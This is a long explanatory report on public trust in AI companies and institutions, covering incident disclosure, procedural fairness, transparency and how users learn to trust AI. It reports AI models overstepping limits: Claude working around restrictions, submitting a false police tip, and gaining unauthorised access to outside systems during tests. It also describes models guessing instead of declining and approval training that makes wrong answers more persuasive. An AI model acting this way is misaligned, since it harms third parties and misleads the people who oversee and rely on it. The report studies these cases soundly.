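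In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis the next month. It cited cost and competition, so it is hard to say how much the loss of trust contributed.

### When the company reports its own failures

In October 2026, Anthropic published reports of unintended conduct by its own models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

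The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the organisations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

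The company's assessment and the news coverage were very different in tone. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported the police's complaint that Anthropic had not informed them for months. The police spoke of "real victims" and "grieving families", and a reader of Anthropic's assessment might not realise how seriously they took the matter. The headline, however, might leave readers unaware that no detective had acted on the tip.

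A delay of more than two months could have two causes, which should affect trust differently. If Anthropic took most of that time to find the tip, its monitoring was weak. If it found the tip early and waited, it was slow to tell people with a right to know, which is closer to what Cruise did. A company can prevent this doubt by publishing the dates when the event happened, when it found out and when it told those affected.

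The disclosure is still some evidence of honesty. The police had not noticed the tip, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. If an honest company is three times as likely to disclose this as a dishonest one, someone who was 95% confident in the company's honesty should become 98% confident, and someone who was 50% confident should become 75% confident. Disclosure therefore raises trust most among people who are undecided about the company, provided that they hear of it and think it was voluntary.

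No poll seems to have measured how these reports affected trust in Anthropic. Navigator's monthly figures can't show this because they concern AI in general. An experiment like Martin and colleagues' could measure the effect. Researchers would randomly assign people to read Anthropic's report, a news story about the police complaint, or an unrelated article, and then ask how much they trust the company. A fourth group could read that the police had discovered the tip themselves. Comparing this group with the first would show how much trust voluntary disclosure preserves.

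### Apologies, explanations and early disclosure

Studies of politicians have produced conflicting findings on how best to respond to an accusation. According to von Sikorski's review, Chanley and colleagues found that politicians who justified their actions by moral principles did better than those who denied them, while Johnson found that denying the charge and attacking the accusers could work better. Von Sikorski concludes that the effect of apology compared with denial is still unclear.

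Psychologists have found that the best way to restore trust after an accusation depends on what the accusation is. In experiments that Peter Kim and colleagues published in 2004, people judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. This is probably because people think someone can learn the rules after a mistake, but take an apology for cheating as confirmation that she cheats.

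But if the applicant did cheat, the trust she regains by denying it is unwarranted. A false denial by an AI company also adds another concealment to its record, with the effect already described. The company is better off if it can show that an incident was a failure of competence and correct that failure.

An explanation gives people a reason to trust a system again only if it changes how they should expect the system to perform. Suppose a hospital's AI scan reader misses a tumour behind the heart. The hospital could apologise and say it takes safety seriously, but patients would learn nothing about how the system will perform on the next scan. It could instead report that the system had missed 30% of tumours in that position, that the maker had retrained it, and that it now misses 8% in a new test. Patients would then have reason to trust the system more than before, though they might also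 ask why nobody had tested for this earlier.

The evidence for disclosing early is more consistent. Crisis communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news first. Experiments by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that this made the organisation more credible, and that people who found it more credible thought the crisis less severe. Participants were reacting to written stories, so the effect may not last through weeks of hostile coverage. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, give a more general reason to expect a benefit, since over fifty years of research suggests that people trust others more when they seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves.

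Changing how a company works may do more than any statement. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations after the incidents on real websites. This directly lowers the chance of a repeat. Poortinga and Pidgeon's participants also valued ways to hold companies to account, including liability for damage and a test that could detect genetically modified produce, neither of which depends on believing what the company says.

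### How to publish an incident rate

A company that wants trust to follow its reliability has to publish how often its systems fail, and that rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 test runs, or about one in five, a Claude model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what the company's models did. The search found four incidents in which models gained access to outside systems without permission, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

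Neither figure is the chance that Claude will do something similar for an ordinary user. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off safeguards that apply to Anthropic's general-release models, so incidents were more likely than in normal use. Many of the 481 million transcripts probably came from tasks with no internet access, where such an incident could not happen. A first scan found signs of access in 9.2 million of them. Among those, the rate is one in 2.3 million, about 50 times the rate across all the transcripts.

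The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how much it searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The company acknowledged that the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Suppose a company checks a random tenth of its transcripts one year and finds 4 incidents, then checks all of them the next year and finds 30. The headlines will report a sevenfold increase, but the first year's total was probably about 40, so incidents probably fell by about a quarter. A company that searches less will look safer, and readers can correct for this only if it publishes how much it searched.

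A record with no incidents needs the same care. If fleet B had driven its million miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, because the upper end of the 95% range for zero events is about 3 divided by the distance. Its owner could truthfully advertise zero crashes, but the evidence would not show that B was safer than A.

These problems suggest what a useful incident report should contain.

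| What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The number of miles, scans or tasks in which the failure could have happened | Taking the busiest system for the most dangerous |
| The definition of an incident, with separate figures for minor and serious harm | Treating a spam form and an injury as equal |
| The number of records searched, and how | Rewarding companies that do not look |
| Separate figures for each version and for tests and normal use | Judging a new model by an old one's record |
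| The range of rates that fits the data | Reading too much into a short record |
| The rate for whatever people would use instead, such as human drivers | Rejecting a system for failures that the alternative has more often |

The company should settle these choices before it knows the results, because otherwise it can pick the definition that makes it look best. It should also publish on a regular schedule and in the same format each time. If it reports only after something has gone wrong, readers will hear about the rate only when they are already thinking about a failure. Regular figures let them compare the next headline with past years. If fleet A's owner has reported about 50 crashes a year for several years and reports 52 this year, people who read a detailed newspaper story about the latest crash can find out that the fleet is about as safe as it was.

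## What fair procedure and openness add

Procedural fairness is how fairly an authority treats people when making a decision, regardless of the result. Suppose a benefits office turns down two applicants. One receives a refusal letter with no explanation. The other meets an official who listens to her, shows her the rule and explains how it applies to her income. The second applicant will probably trust the office more, even though both were refused.

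If fair treatment raises trust whatever the result, the office could gain trust without making any of its decisions more accurate. Whether that trust is warranted depends on what people trust the office to do, and on whether a badly run office could have treated them the same way.

### Tyler's account

The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Court Review*, names four things that people want from a court or another authority:

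- Voice: a chance to tell their side before the authority decides
- Neutrality: consistent rules, and openness about how the authority applies them
- Respect: courtesy, and regard for their rights
- Good motives (which Tyler calls trust): signs that the decision-maker is sincere and cares about them

In a study of people's experiences with courts, all four factors were associated with a belief that the procedure was fair, voice and neutrality most strongly. A favourable result had no direct influence on that belief. Tyler also cites studies that interviewed people before and after they dealt with legal authorities. These found that people could trust an authority more after it decided against them than they had before, as long as it had behaved fairly.

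This could explain why some court reforms have done so little to build trust. In the same issue, David Rottman describes a 1977 survey that compared three US states with reformed court systems and three without. People in the reformed states were no more likely to know of recent changes, and no more supportive of their courts. The reformers had worked on structure, cost and delay, but Rottman argues that the public cared about how judges and staff treated people.

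People also act on this preference. When New Jersey introduced quick, informal arbitration hearings for car accident claims, officials expected fewer trials. But the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many people who would have settled chose a hearing (MacCoun, 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*). They rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money.

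Psychologists disagree about why procedure matters. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, thought people valued voice because it gave them some control over the result. Tyler and Allan Lind think people value it more as a sign of their standing in the group. A later theory holds that people often can't tell whether a decision was right, so they use the procedure as a clue. In laboratory experiments that support this theory, voice had less effect on people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. If the theory is right, procedure will influence trust in an AI system most where the public knows least about its reliability.

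### The gap between people with and without a say

In the OECD's 2025 survey, trust in the national government was 69% among respondents who felt that people like them have a say in what the government does, and 22% among those who felt they had no say.

This correlation does not show that having a say causes trust. Party support explains only a little of the 47-point gap. Supporters of a governing party are more likely than others to feel they have a say (38% against 25%), and they also trust the government more, but the OECD's figures imply that party support alone would produce a gap of about 4 points.

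More seriously, both answers may express the same general opinion. Someone who trusts the government may assume that it listens to people like her, even if she has never told it anything. Researchers have to vary how fairly people are treated to find out whether fair treatment causes trust.

### Field trials with the police

Police in Queensland, Australia, tested fair procedure at roadside breath tests in 2009 and 2010. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly divided 60 operations into two groups. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a US government summary of the trial, officers in the comparison group gave the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds. In the other group, they also told drivers that the stop was random, explained their worries about drink-driving,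 asked for suggestions and thanked the drivers.

Drivers who heard the longer script rated the police as fairer. Their satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, so about 57% of them were more satisfied than the average driver in the comparison group. More of them said the stop had changed their view of the police (17.4% against 12.5%), but that answer doesn't show whether the change was for the better. Only 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire.

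MacQueen and Bradford (2015) then tried to repeat the result in Scotland. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* reports their trial with 20 road police units during a Christmas safety campaign. They matched the units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to cover a list of key messages with drivers and hand out a leaflet. Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the new messages. The intervention seems to have prevented an improvement, but the evidence is weak because only 6.6% of drivers replied and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The trial found no clear effect on general trust in the police.

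Scottish officers already explained stops and tried to put drivers at ease, so the messages could add less than in Queensland. The messages may also have made conversations longer or more stilted. For *Where did it all go wrong*, MacQueen and Bradford (2016) interviewed nine groups of officers who had taken part. Many officers had misunderstood the trial, which came soon after Scotland's regional forces merged. Officers who felt that their organisation treated them unfairly did not always follow the instructions, and their resentment may have affected how they spoke to drivers.

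Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a much stronger intervention in three American cities. They randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets to two groups and 28 officers to patrol them. Half of the officers received 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Observers rode with the officers, without knowing which ones were trained, and recorded their behavior. Interviewers surveyed residents before and after the nine-month trial.

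| What the researchers measured | Trained officers and their streets, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Officers' fairness, as rated by observers | 0.39 standard deviations higher |
| Officers' disrespect, as rated by observers | 0.51 standard deviations lower |
| Arrests | More than 60% fewer |
| Recorded crime | 14% fewer incidents |
| Residents' belief that police harass people | 0.47 standard deviations lower |
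| Residents' belief that police use too much force | 0.34 standard deviations lower |
| Residents' rating of police fairness | No clear difference |
| Residents' view of the police as a legitimate authority | No clear difference |

The training clearly changed officers' conduct, and residents noticed less harassment and force, but they did not come to see the police as fairer or more legitimate. One possible reason is that untrained officers still did about 40% to 50% of the policing on these streets. The trial could also reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed one as small as Queensland's. Many of these residents also may not have spoken to an officer, whereas the Queensland drivers had just met one.

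*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025), a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, also found that training had positive effects on every measure of fair treatment. So there is good evidence that training can make police treat people better, but much weaker evidence that this raises general trust.

The effect may be larger for other public services. In *Public Service Evaluations, and Political Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust*, Goubin and Gillissen studied eight European countries, partly by giving people invented accounts of good and bad experiences with services. In their preliminary results, a good process raised trust the most, while good outcomes reduced distrust more than they built trust. If that holds up, a benefits office that pays the right amount will avoid distrust, but will need to treat applicants well to gain much trust.

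### What openness does to trust

An authority can also be open about its rules, decisions and results. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 436 effect sizes, found that openness raises trust in government, with a small average effect of 0.13. The effect was weaker when governments released information through computers and when the information was about how they made decisions. It also varied, though not linearly, with how much information governments released and how favourably they presented it.

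The meta-analysis discusses two reasons why openness might fail to increase trust. People may be disappointed by what they learn, or the information may overwhelm or mislead them. If the aim is warranted trust, only the second is a failure, because people who learn that an authority works badly should trust it less.

The average effect on trust is a poor measure of whether openness works. Suppose two passport offices publish their records for the first time. People had assumed that each delivered 70% of its passports on time, but one delivered 90% and the other 50%. If trust rises by 20 points in the better office and falls by 20 in the worse one, the average effect is zero. But people can now tell the offices apart, so the resolution of their trust has improved.

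Some evidence suggests that people respond this way. *Transparency and Government Reputation* (Otálvaro-Ramírez, Scartascini and Streb, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Alessandro and colleagues, in which people who learned that a government was doing better than it had promised trusted it more than people who learned that it was doing worse.

Their own experiment was about the mayor of Buenos Aires, who had published a list of commitments after winning office, such as helping 20,000 families own a home. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about the commitments. Two other groups also learned how far the government had kept them, either across the city or in their own district. A fourth group received no information. Information raised trust by about 0.1 standard deviations. Reports on kept promises tended to raise trust more than the promises alone, but the difference could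 easily be due to chance.

The whole effect came from people who had vaguely heard of the commitments. Those who had never heard of them didn't respond, and Otálvaro-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that this group judges governments by deeds rather than words. People with moderate trust responded most. But most residents already considered the government fairly trustworthy, and the researchers did not vary its actual performance, so the experiment can't show whether openness would have lowered trust in a government that performed worse.

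Otálvaro-Ramírez and colleagues also offer a theory of why openness should raise trust at all. An honest government can publish its plans and results at little cost. A dishonest one has to hide what it is doing, which costs some dishonest governments so much that they stay closed. Openness is then evidence of honesty, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

Belief in honesty after openness = H ÷ (H + D × S)

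Here H is the prior probability that the government is honest, D is the probability that it is dishonest, and S is the share of dishonest governments that can fake openness. If H and D are both 50% and a fifth of dishonest governments can fake openness, belief in honesty rises to 83%. If all of them can, belief stays at 50%, because honest and dishonest governments then look equally open.

### Decisions made by algorithm

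An agency that uses an algorithm to make or support decisions can let outsiders inspect the algorithm, or it can explain each decision to the person concerned. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared the two approaches in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust more than access to the algorithm did, and some of the added trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. The effects differed between the two cases, so they may depend on the kind of decision.

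This makes sense, since few visa applicants could learn much from computer code. But the explanation, which raised trust more, is also easier to fake because the agency writes it. Access to the code lets experts look for faults.

An explanation can increase people's trust in a system even when it contains no information or leaves out what the system relies on. In a small 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues, 30 people used a program that recommended food. Some received real explanations, some received empty ones, and others received none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people with legal training an explanation of a model for bail decisions. The model relied on race and gender, but the explanation left both out and mentioned related characteristics instead. This explanation made participants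 far more willing to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected.

People may also see a procedure as fairer when they can give opinions that have no effect on the outcome. MacCoun describes an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which students had to accept a workload. One group had no say. Another gave opinions before the experimenter decided, and the experimenter then made the workload more like what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the decision was final, asked for their opinions anyway, and then repeated the decision. The third group thought the procedure was less fair than the second group did, but fairer than the group with no say did. The third group also felt that they had more control than the group with no say, although neither group had any.

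Openness about using AI can lower trust. In 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who did not mention it. An organisation that looked only at its trust ratings would have reason to hide its use of AI and write soothing explanations.

### When trust won by procedure is warranted

Fair procedure can make decisions more accurate. If a benefits office lets applicants comment before it decides, an applicant may point out that the office has used last year's income. People also consider accuracy when they judge fairness. In *What Is Procedural Justice*, Tyler found that seven things influenced whether people thought legal authorities had acted fairly, including the quality of the decisions and the opportunities to correct errors.

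The procedure that people find fairest is not always the most accurate. MacCoun reports that most of the American students in Thibaut and Walker's studies preferred an adversarial procedure, in which each side has an advocate, to an investigation by a neutral official. In another of their experiments, the adversarial procedure gave the decision-maker a more distorted selection of the facts. Someone who trusts a court's verdicts because each side had an advocate may therefore be relying on a feature that makes some verdicts less accurate.

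An authority may also owe people good procedure, whether or not it improves accuracy. An applicant deserves courtesy and reasons even if they don't change the decision. If the office starts to provide them, she is right to trust it more to treat her properly, because that treatment is part of trustworthiness. But she has no new reason to trust its calculations, so her trust is unwarranted if she takes a considerate letter as a sign that the amount is correct.

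Critics think authorities exploit this confusion. MacCoun describes a case where the lawyers had privately agreed on a settlement, but one feared his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then accepted the settlement.

Tyler would answer that courts exist to settle conflicts, that many people have to lose, and that society benefits if they can accept losing. That is a good defence when the decision is right or when no decision could satisfy both sides, but not when the authority has made a mistake. An applicant whom the office wrongly refuses is better off angry enough to appeal than content with a kind explanation, and if she doesn't appeal, the office may never discover its error.

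### A test for each measure

The Center for Court Innovation's *To Be Fair* (2017) recommends procedural fairness partly because it is "relatively low-cost and easy to implement". That helps courts that want to treat people better, but a court with bad judgement could adopt it too, so the public should not take procedural fairness as evidence of good judgement.

The signalling model suggests a test for any procedural measure. If the measure would be as easy to adopt for an unreliable system as for a reliable one, it gives no reason to think the system is reliable, though it may still be worth having. The table applies this test to a benefits office that uses an algorithm.

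| Measure | Cost to an unreliable system, compared with a reliable one | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous messages | The same | None |
| A chance to comment after a final decision | The same | None |
| A general explanation, such as "based on your circumstances" | The same | None |
| The income figure and rule behind each decision | Higher, because applicants can find mistakes | Some |
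| Public access to the algorithm | Higher only if outsiders test it | Depends on the testing |
| Appeals to someone who can change the decision | Higher, because more people appeal and win | Good, if the office publishes the results |
| Compensation for each wrong decision | Higher, because it pays more often | Good, if people can prove mistakes |

Human courtesy is harder to copy than the table implies, as the Scottish police found, but a chatbot can produce polite and caring language very easily. This is especially concerning because *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* found that fair procedure affected the legitimacy of courts mainly through people's sense that judges cared about them, and less through how fairly judges seemed to make decisions.

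The cost of appeals can differ greatly. Suppose two offices each make 10,000 decisions a year, and 2% are wrong at one and 20% at the other. Suppose also that half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, as do 3% of those with a correct one, and that reviewers always reach the right answer.

| | Office with 2% errors | Office with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 394 | 1,240 |
| Decisions overturned | 100 | 1,000 |
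| Cost at $200 per appeal | $78,800 | $248,000 |

The worse office pays about three times as much and has to publish ten times as many overturned decisions. It can avoid both by making appeals difficult or telling reviewers to agree with the algorithm. An appeals process is therefore good evidence only if applicants can easily use it and the reviewers are independent, which outside auditors can check.

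An agency can also test a measure before adopting it. It could show people decisions from an accurate algorithm and an inaccurate one, with and without the proposed explanation, and ask how many of the next 100 decisions they expect each algorithm to get right. The explanation helps people place their trust well if it widens the gap between their estimates for the two algorithms, even if average trust stays the same.

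## How people who use AI learn how far to trust it

People who use a chatbot or a navigation app every day see hundreds of its answers, while someone who applies for a benefit may deal with the office's algorithm only once. Experience alone might therefore teach daily users to trust a system as much as its reliability warrants. How well this works depends on how many of its errors they notice.

### When experience can teach

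A driver whose navigation app sends her down a closed road finds out within minutes that the app was wrong, and can see how it does the next day. A false citation is harder to notice. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the other side's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases. Most documents don't have an opponent checking every reference. Poor medical advice can be even harder to notice. If a chatbot tells someone with a headache to rest and she feels better by Friday, she can't tell whether the advice helped, and if the chatbot missed something serious, she may not find out for a year.

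Suppose a user counts the errors she notices and assumes that every other answer was right. Then:

Apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

The table uses invented figures for three systems that are equally unreliable.

| | True error rate | Share of errors noticed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Legal citations | 10% | 20% | 2% |
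| Medical advice | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

Missed errors also make systems harder to compare. If one chatbot gets 10% of citations wrong and another 20%, a user who notices a fifth of the errors in each will see error rates of 2% and 4%. A 10-point difference in reliability then produces only a 2-point difference in her trust, which is a resolution of 0.2.

People learn little from rare errors, even obvious ones. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, about 90% of people who use it 100 times will see no failure. If it fails once in 200 uses, about 61% will see none. Most users of either system would report a perfect record, although one fails five times as often.

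### Aversion, appreciation and observed accuracy

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, named people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors. In five experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts and learned the results were less likely to choose it than those who had seen no results, even though human forecasts of the students' success had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. Some rejected the model even after seeing it outperform the person.

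Giving people a little control over the forecasts removed much of this aversion. In a follow-up that the same three researchers published in 2018, about three-quarters of participants chose a model when they could adjust each forecast slightly, compared with about a third when they had to use its forecasts unchanged.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation, in 2019. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, compared with 30% when they thought it came from other people. Professional forecasters in national security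 took less notice of advice from either source and were less accurate as a result.

The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. The participants in Logg and her colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the earlier experiments who had seen no results were also fairly willing to choose the model. People seem to expect algorithms to be accurate and then react strongly when they see one fail.

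Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach compared the effects of what people are told about a model's accuracy and what they see of it. In a 2019 experiment, about 2,000 people used a model to help them predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The researchers gave different groups different figures, from 60% to 95%, for how often the model had been right in earlier tests. At first, people who had heard a higher figure followed the model more. After 20 predictions they learned how well it had done, and the stated figure then had much less effect on whether they followed it.

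*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other studies that support this. In one, a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence score beside each prediction did. In the other, trust rose over time in systems that were right at least 70% of the time and fell in less accurate ones. So people can learn how far to trust a system when they find out whether each prediction was right.

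### Relying on AI in the right cases

The early experiments mostly asked whether people relied on algorithms too much or too little. Researchers now more often ask whether people can tell when to rely on them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of this question, most of them published since 2023. About half use two measures that count only the cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice conflict:

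- Relative AI reliance: how often a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice
- Relative self-reliance: how often a person who was right at first rejects incorrect advice

Suppose a doctor reads scans before seeing an AI system's verdict. On 20 scans she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to its answer 15 times, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On 10 others she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her own answer 4 times, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Her final answer is right on 19 of the 30 scans. A colleague who always followed the AI would be right on 20, even though he can't recognise any of its errors. He would score higher in a study that measured only final accuracy, and nobody could tell from his score that his results depend entirely on the AI staying as good as it is.

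Later work also suggests that aversion can be stronger in what people say than in what they do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) review six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Only one, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance on the AI fell even less. With only one such study, the pattern needs more testing. If it holds, people may keep following a system after saying they trust it less.

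### What users can tell from an answer

Chatbot users often have only the answer itself from which to judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can do this. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

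The last two columns show how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Answers that were right | Model's internal confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 63% | 78% | 59% |

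The models' internal confidence predicted fairly well which answers were right, but participants received little of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of whether the answer was right. People were still more confident in answers that sounded sure. They were also more confident in long explanations than short ones, although the long ones did not help them tell right answers from wrong.

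Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They knew little about the subjects, so they could realise that an answer was doubtful and still not know the correct one. Outside an experiment people could look it up, so the warning may be more useful in real life.

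These models are old, and current ones answer such questions much better. The finding that people respond to length and tone is more likely to still hold, because it depends on readers as well as models.

### Practice with and without results

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether instructions or practice improve calibration. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while three others saw examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great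 deal.

Only the warning about this limitation reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual cases. Even then, trust in individual predictions differed between the warned group and the group without examples on only three of the six measures of the AI's performance. General trust in the system, measured by a questionnaire at the end, showed no clear effect after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between the groups.

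Practice did not improve calibration either. This is not very surprising, because participants saw the system's output 15 times but never learned which predictions were right.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they were told beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better in some sets than in others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the information they received beforehand added about 3%. But the 31% doesn't show that people learned from the cases. If everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would have been perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would have been off by 20 points. The set explained only 6.4% of the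 variation in trust itself, which is a better indication of how much people noticed.

Nizri and colleagues did show people the results. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of the chance of rain, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans and then learned whether the borrowers had repaid them. Some participants saw a model's raw probabilities, and others saw probabilities that the researchers had corrected to match how often the event happened. For rain, the correction cut the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency from about 9 points to less than 1.

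The correction changed neither trust nor how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. People did trust one version less, in which the outcomes were random and unrelated to the forecasts. They could tell a useless model from a useful one, but not a well-calibrated model from a poorly calibrated one. Nobody could have been expected to do much better with 20 cases, because if a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone typically moves its success rate over that many cases by about 9 points, as large as the gap the correction removed.

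A different adjustment did bring people's decisions closer to the model's predictions, although their stated trust did not change. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To offset this, Nizri and colleagues made the corrected probabilities more extreme, so that a real chance of about 80% appeared as 90%. By the formula they used, people react to a stated 90% roughly as if it were 79%.

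That adjustment is useful for getting people to act on good predictions, but a user who keeps a record will find that events forecast at 90% happen only about 80% of the time, and may reasonably conclude that the system overstates its confidence. It also made people's decisions about rain follow the uncorrected model more closely, so it can increase the influence of bad probabilities as well as good ones.

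### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes figures that show how much chatbot users may be missing. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. One result is a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly when it could have said that it did not know.

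When they can't answer a question correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guesses 4% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Astra's rate is about 15 times Argon's.

A user needs to know how often a model is right when it does answer. Users can calculate this from the test's other results, which include a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which the company has since updated, had the highest accuracy on the page, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score.

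| | Right | Wrong | Right when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | 93% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but a user had better reason to trust a given answer from Carbon. Both models would make fewer errors in everyday use, because these questions are hard and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy.

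The public's trust and use show little sign of reflecting these differences. No published survey seems to have asked people how often they expect particular models to be wrong. ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot in Pew's survey, but many people started using it years ago, so its lead is weak evidence of how they judge accuracy. People also had little chance to choose the two Gemini models, which were available only to selected users in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

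A model that guesses less could even seem worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor. If we assume for simplicity that a model either gives a wrong answer or declines whenever it fails to answer correctly, then in 100 such cases the older model gives 92 wrong answers and declines 8 times, while the newer one gives 51 wrong answers and declines 49 times. A user who notices every refusal but only a fifth of the wrong answers will see about 26 failures from the older model and 59 from the newer one, so the newer model will seem worse to her even though it misleads her far less often.

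### Winning approval without being right

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can't check everything, so they may reward an answer that only looks right. In experiments published in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made it no better at programming or at answering questions about long texts, but made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

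This kind of training can raise trust while reliability falls. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and users notice half of its errors, so it appears to be wrong 5% of the time. An update raises the true error rate to 12% but makes the answers more persuasive, so users notice only a quarter of the errors and the chatbot appears to be wrong 3% of the time.

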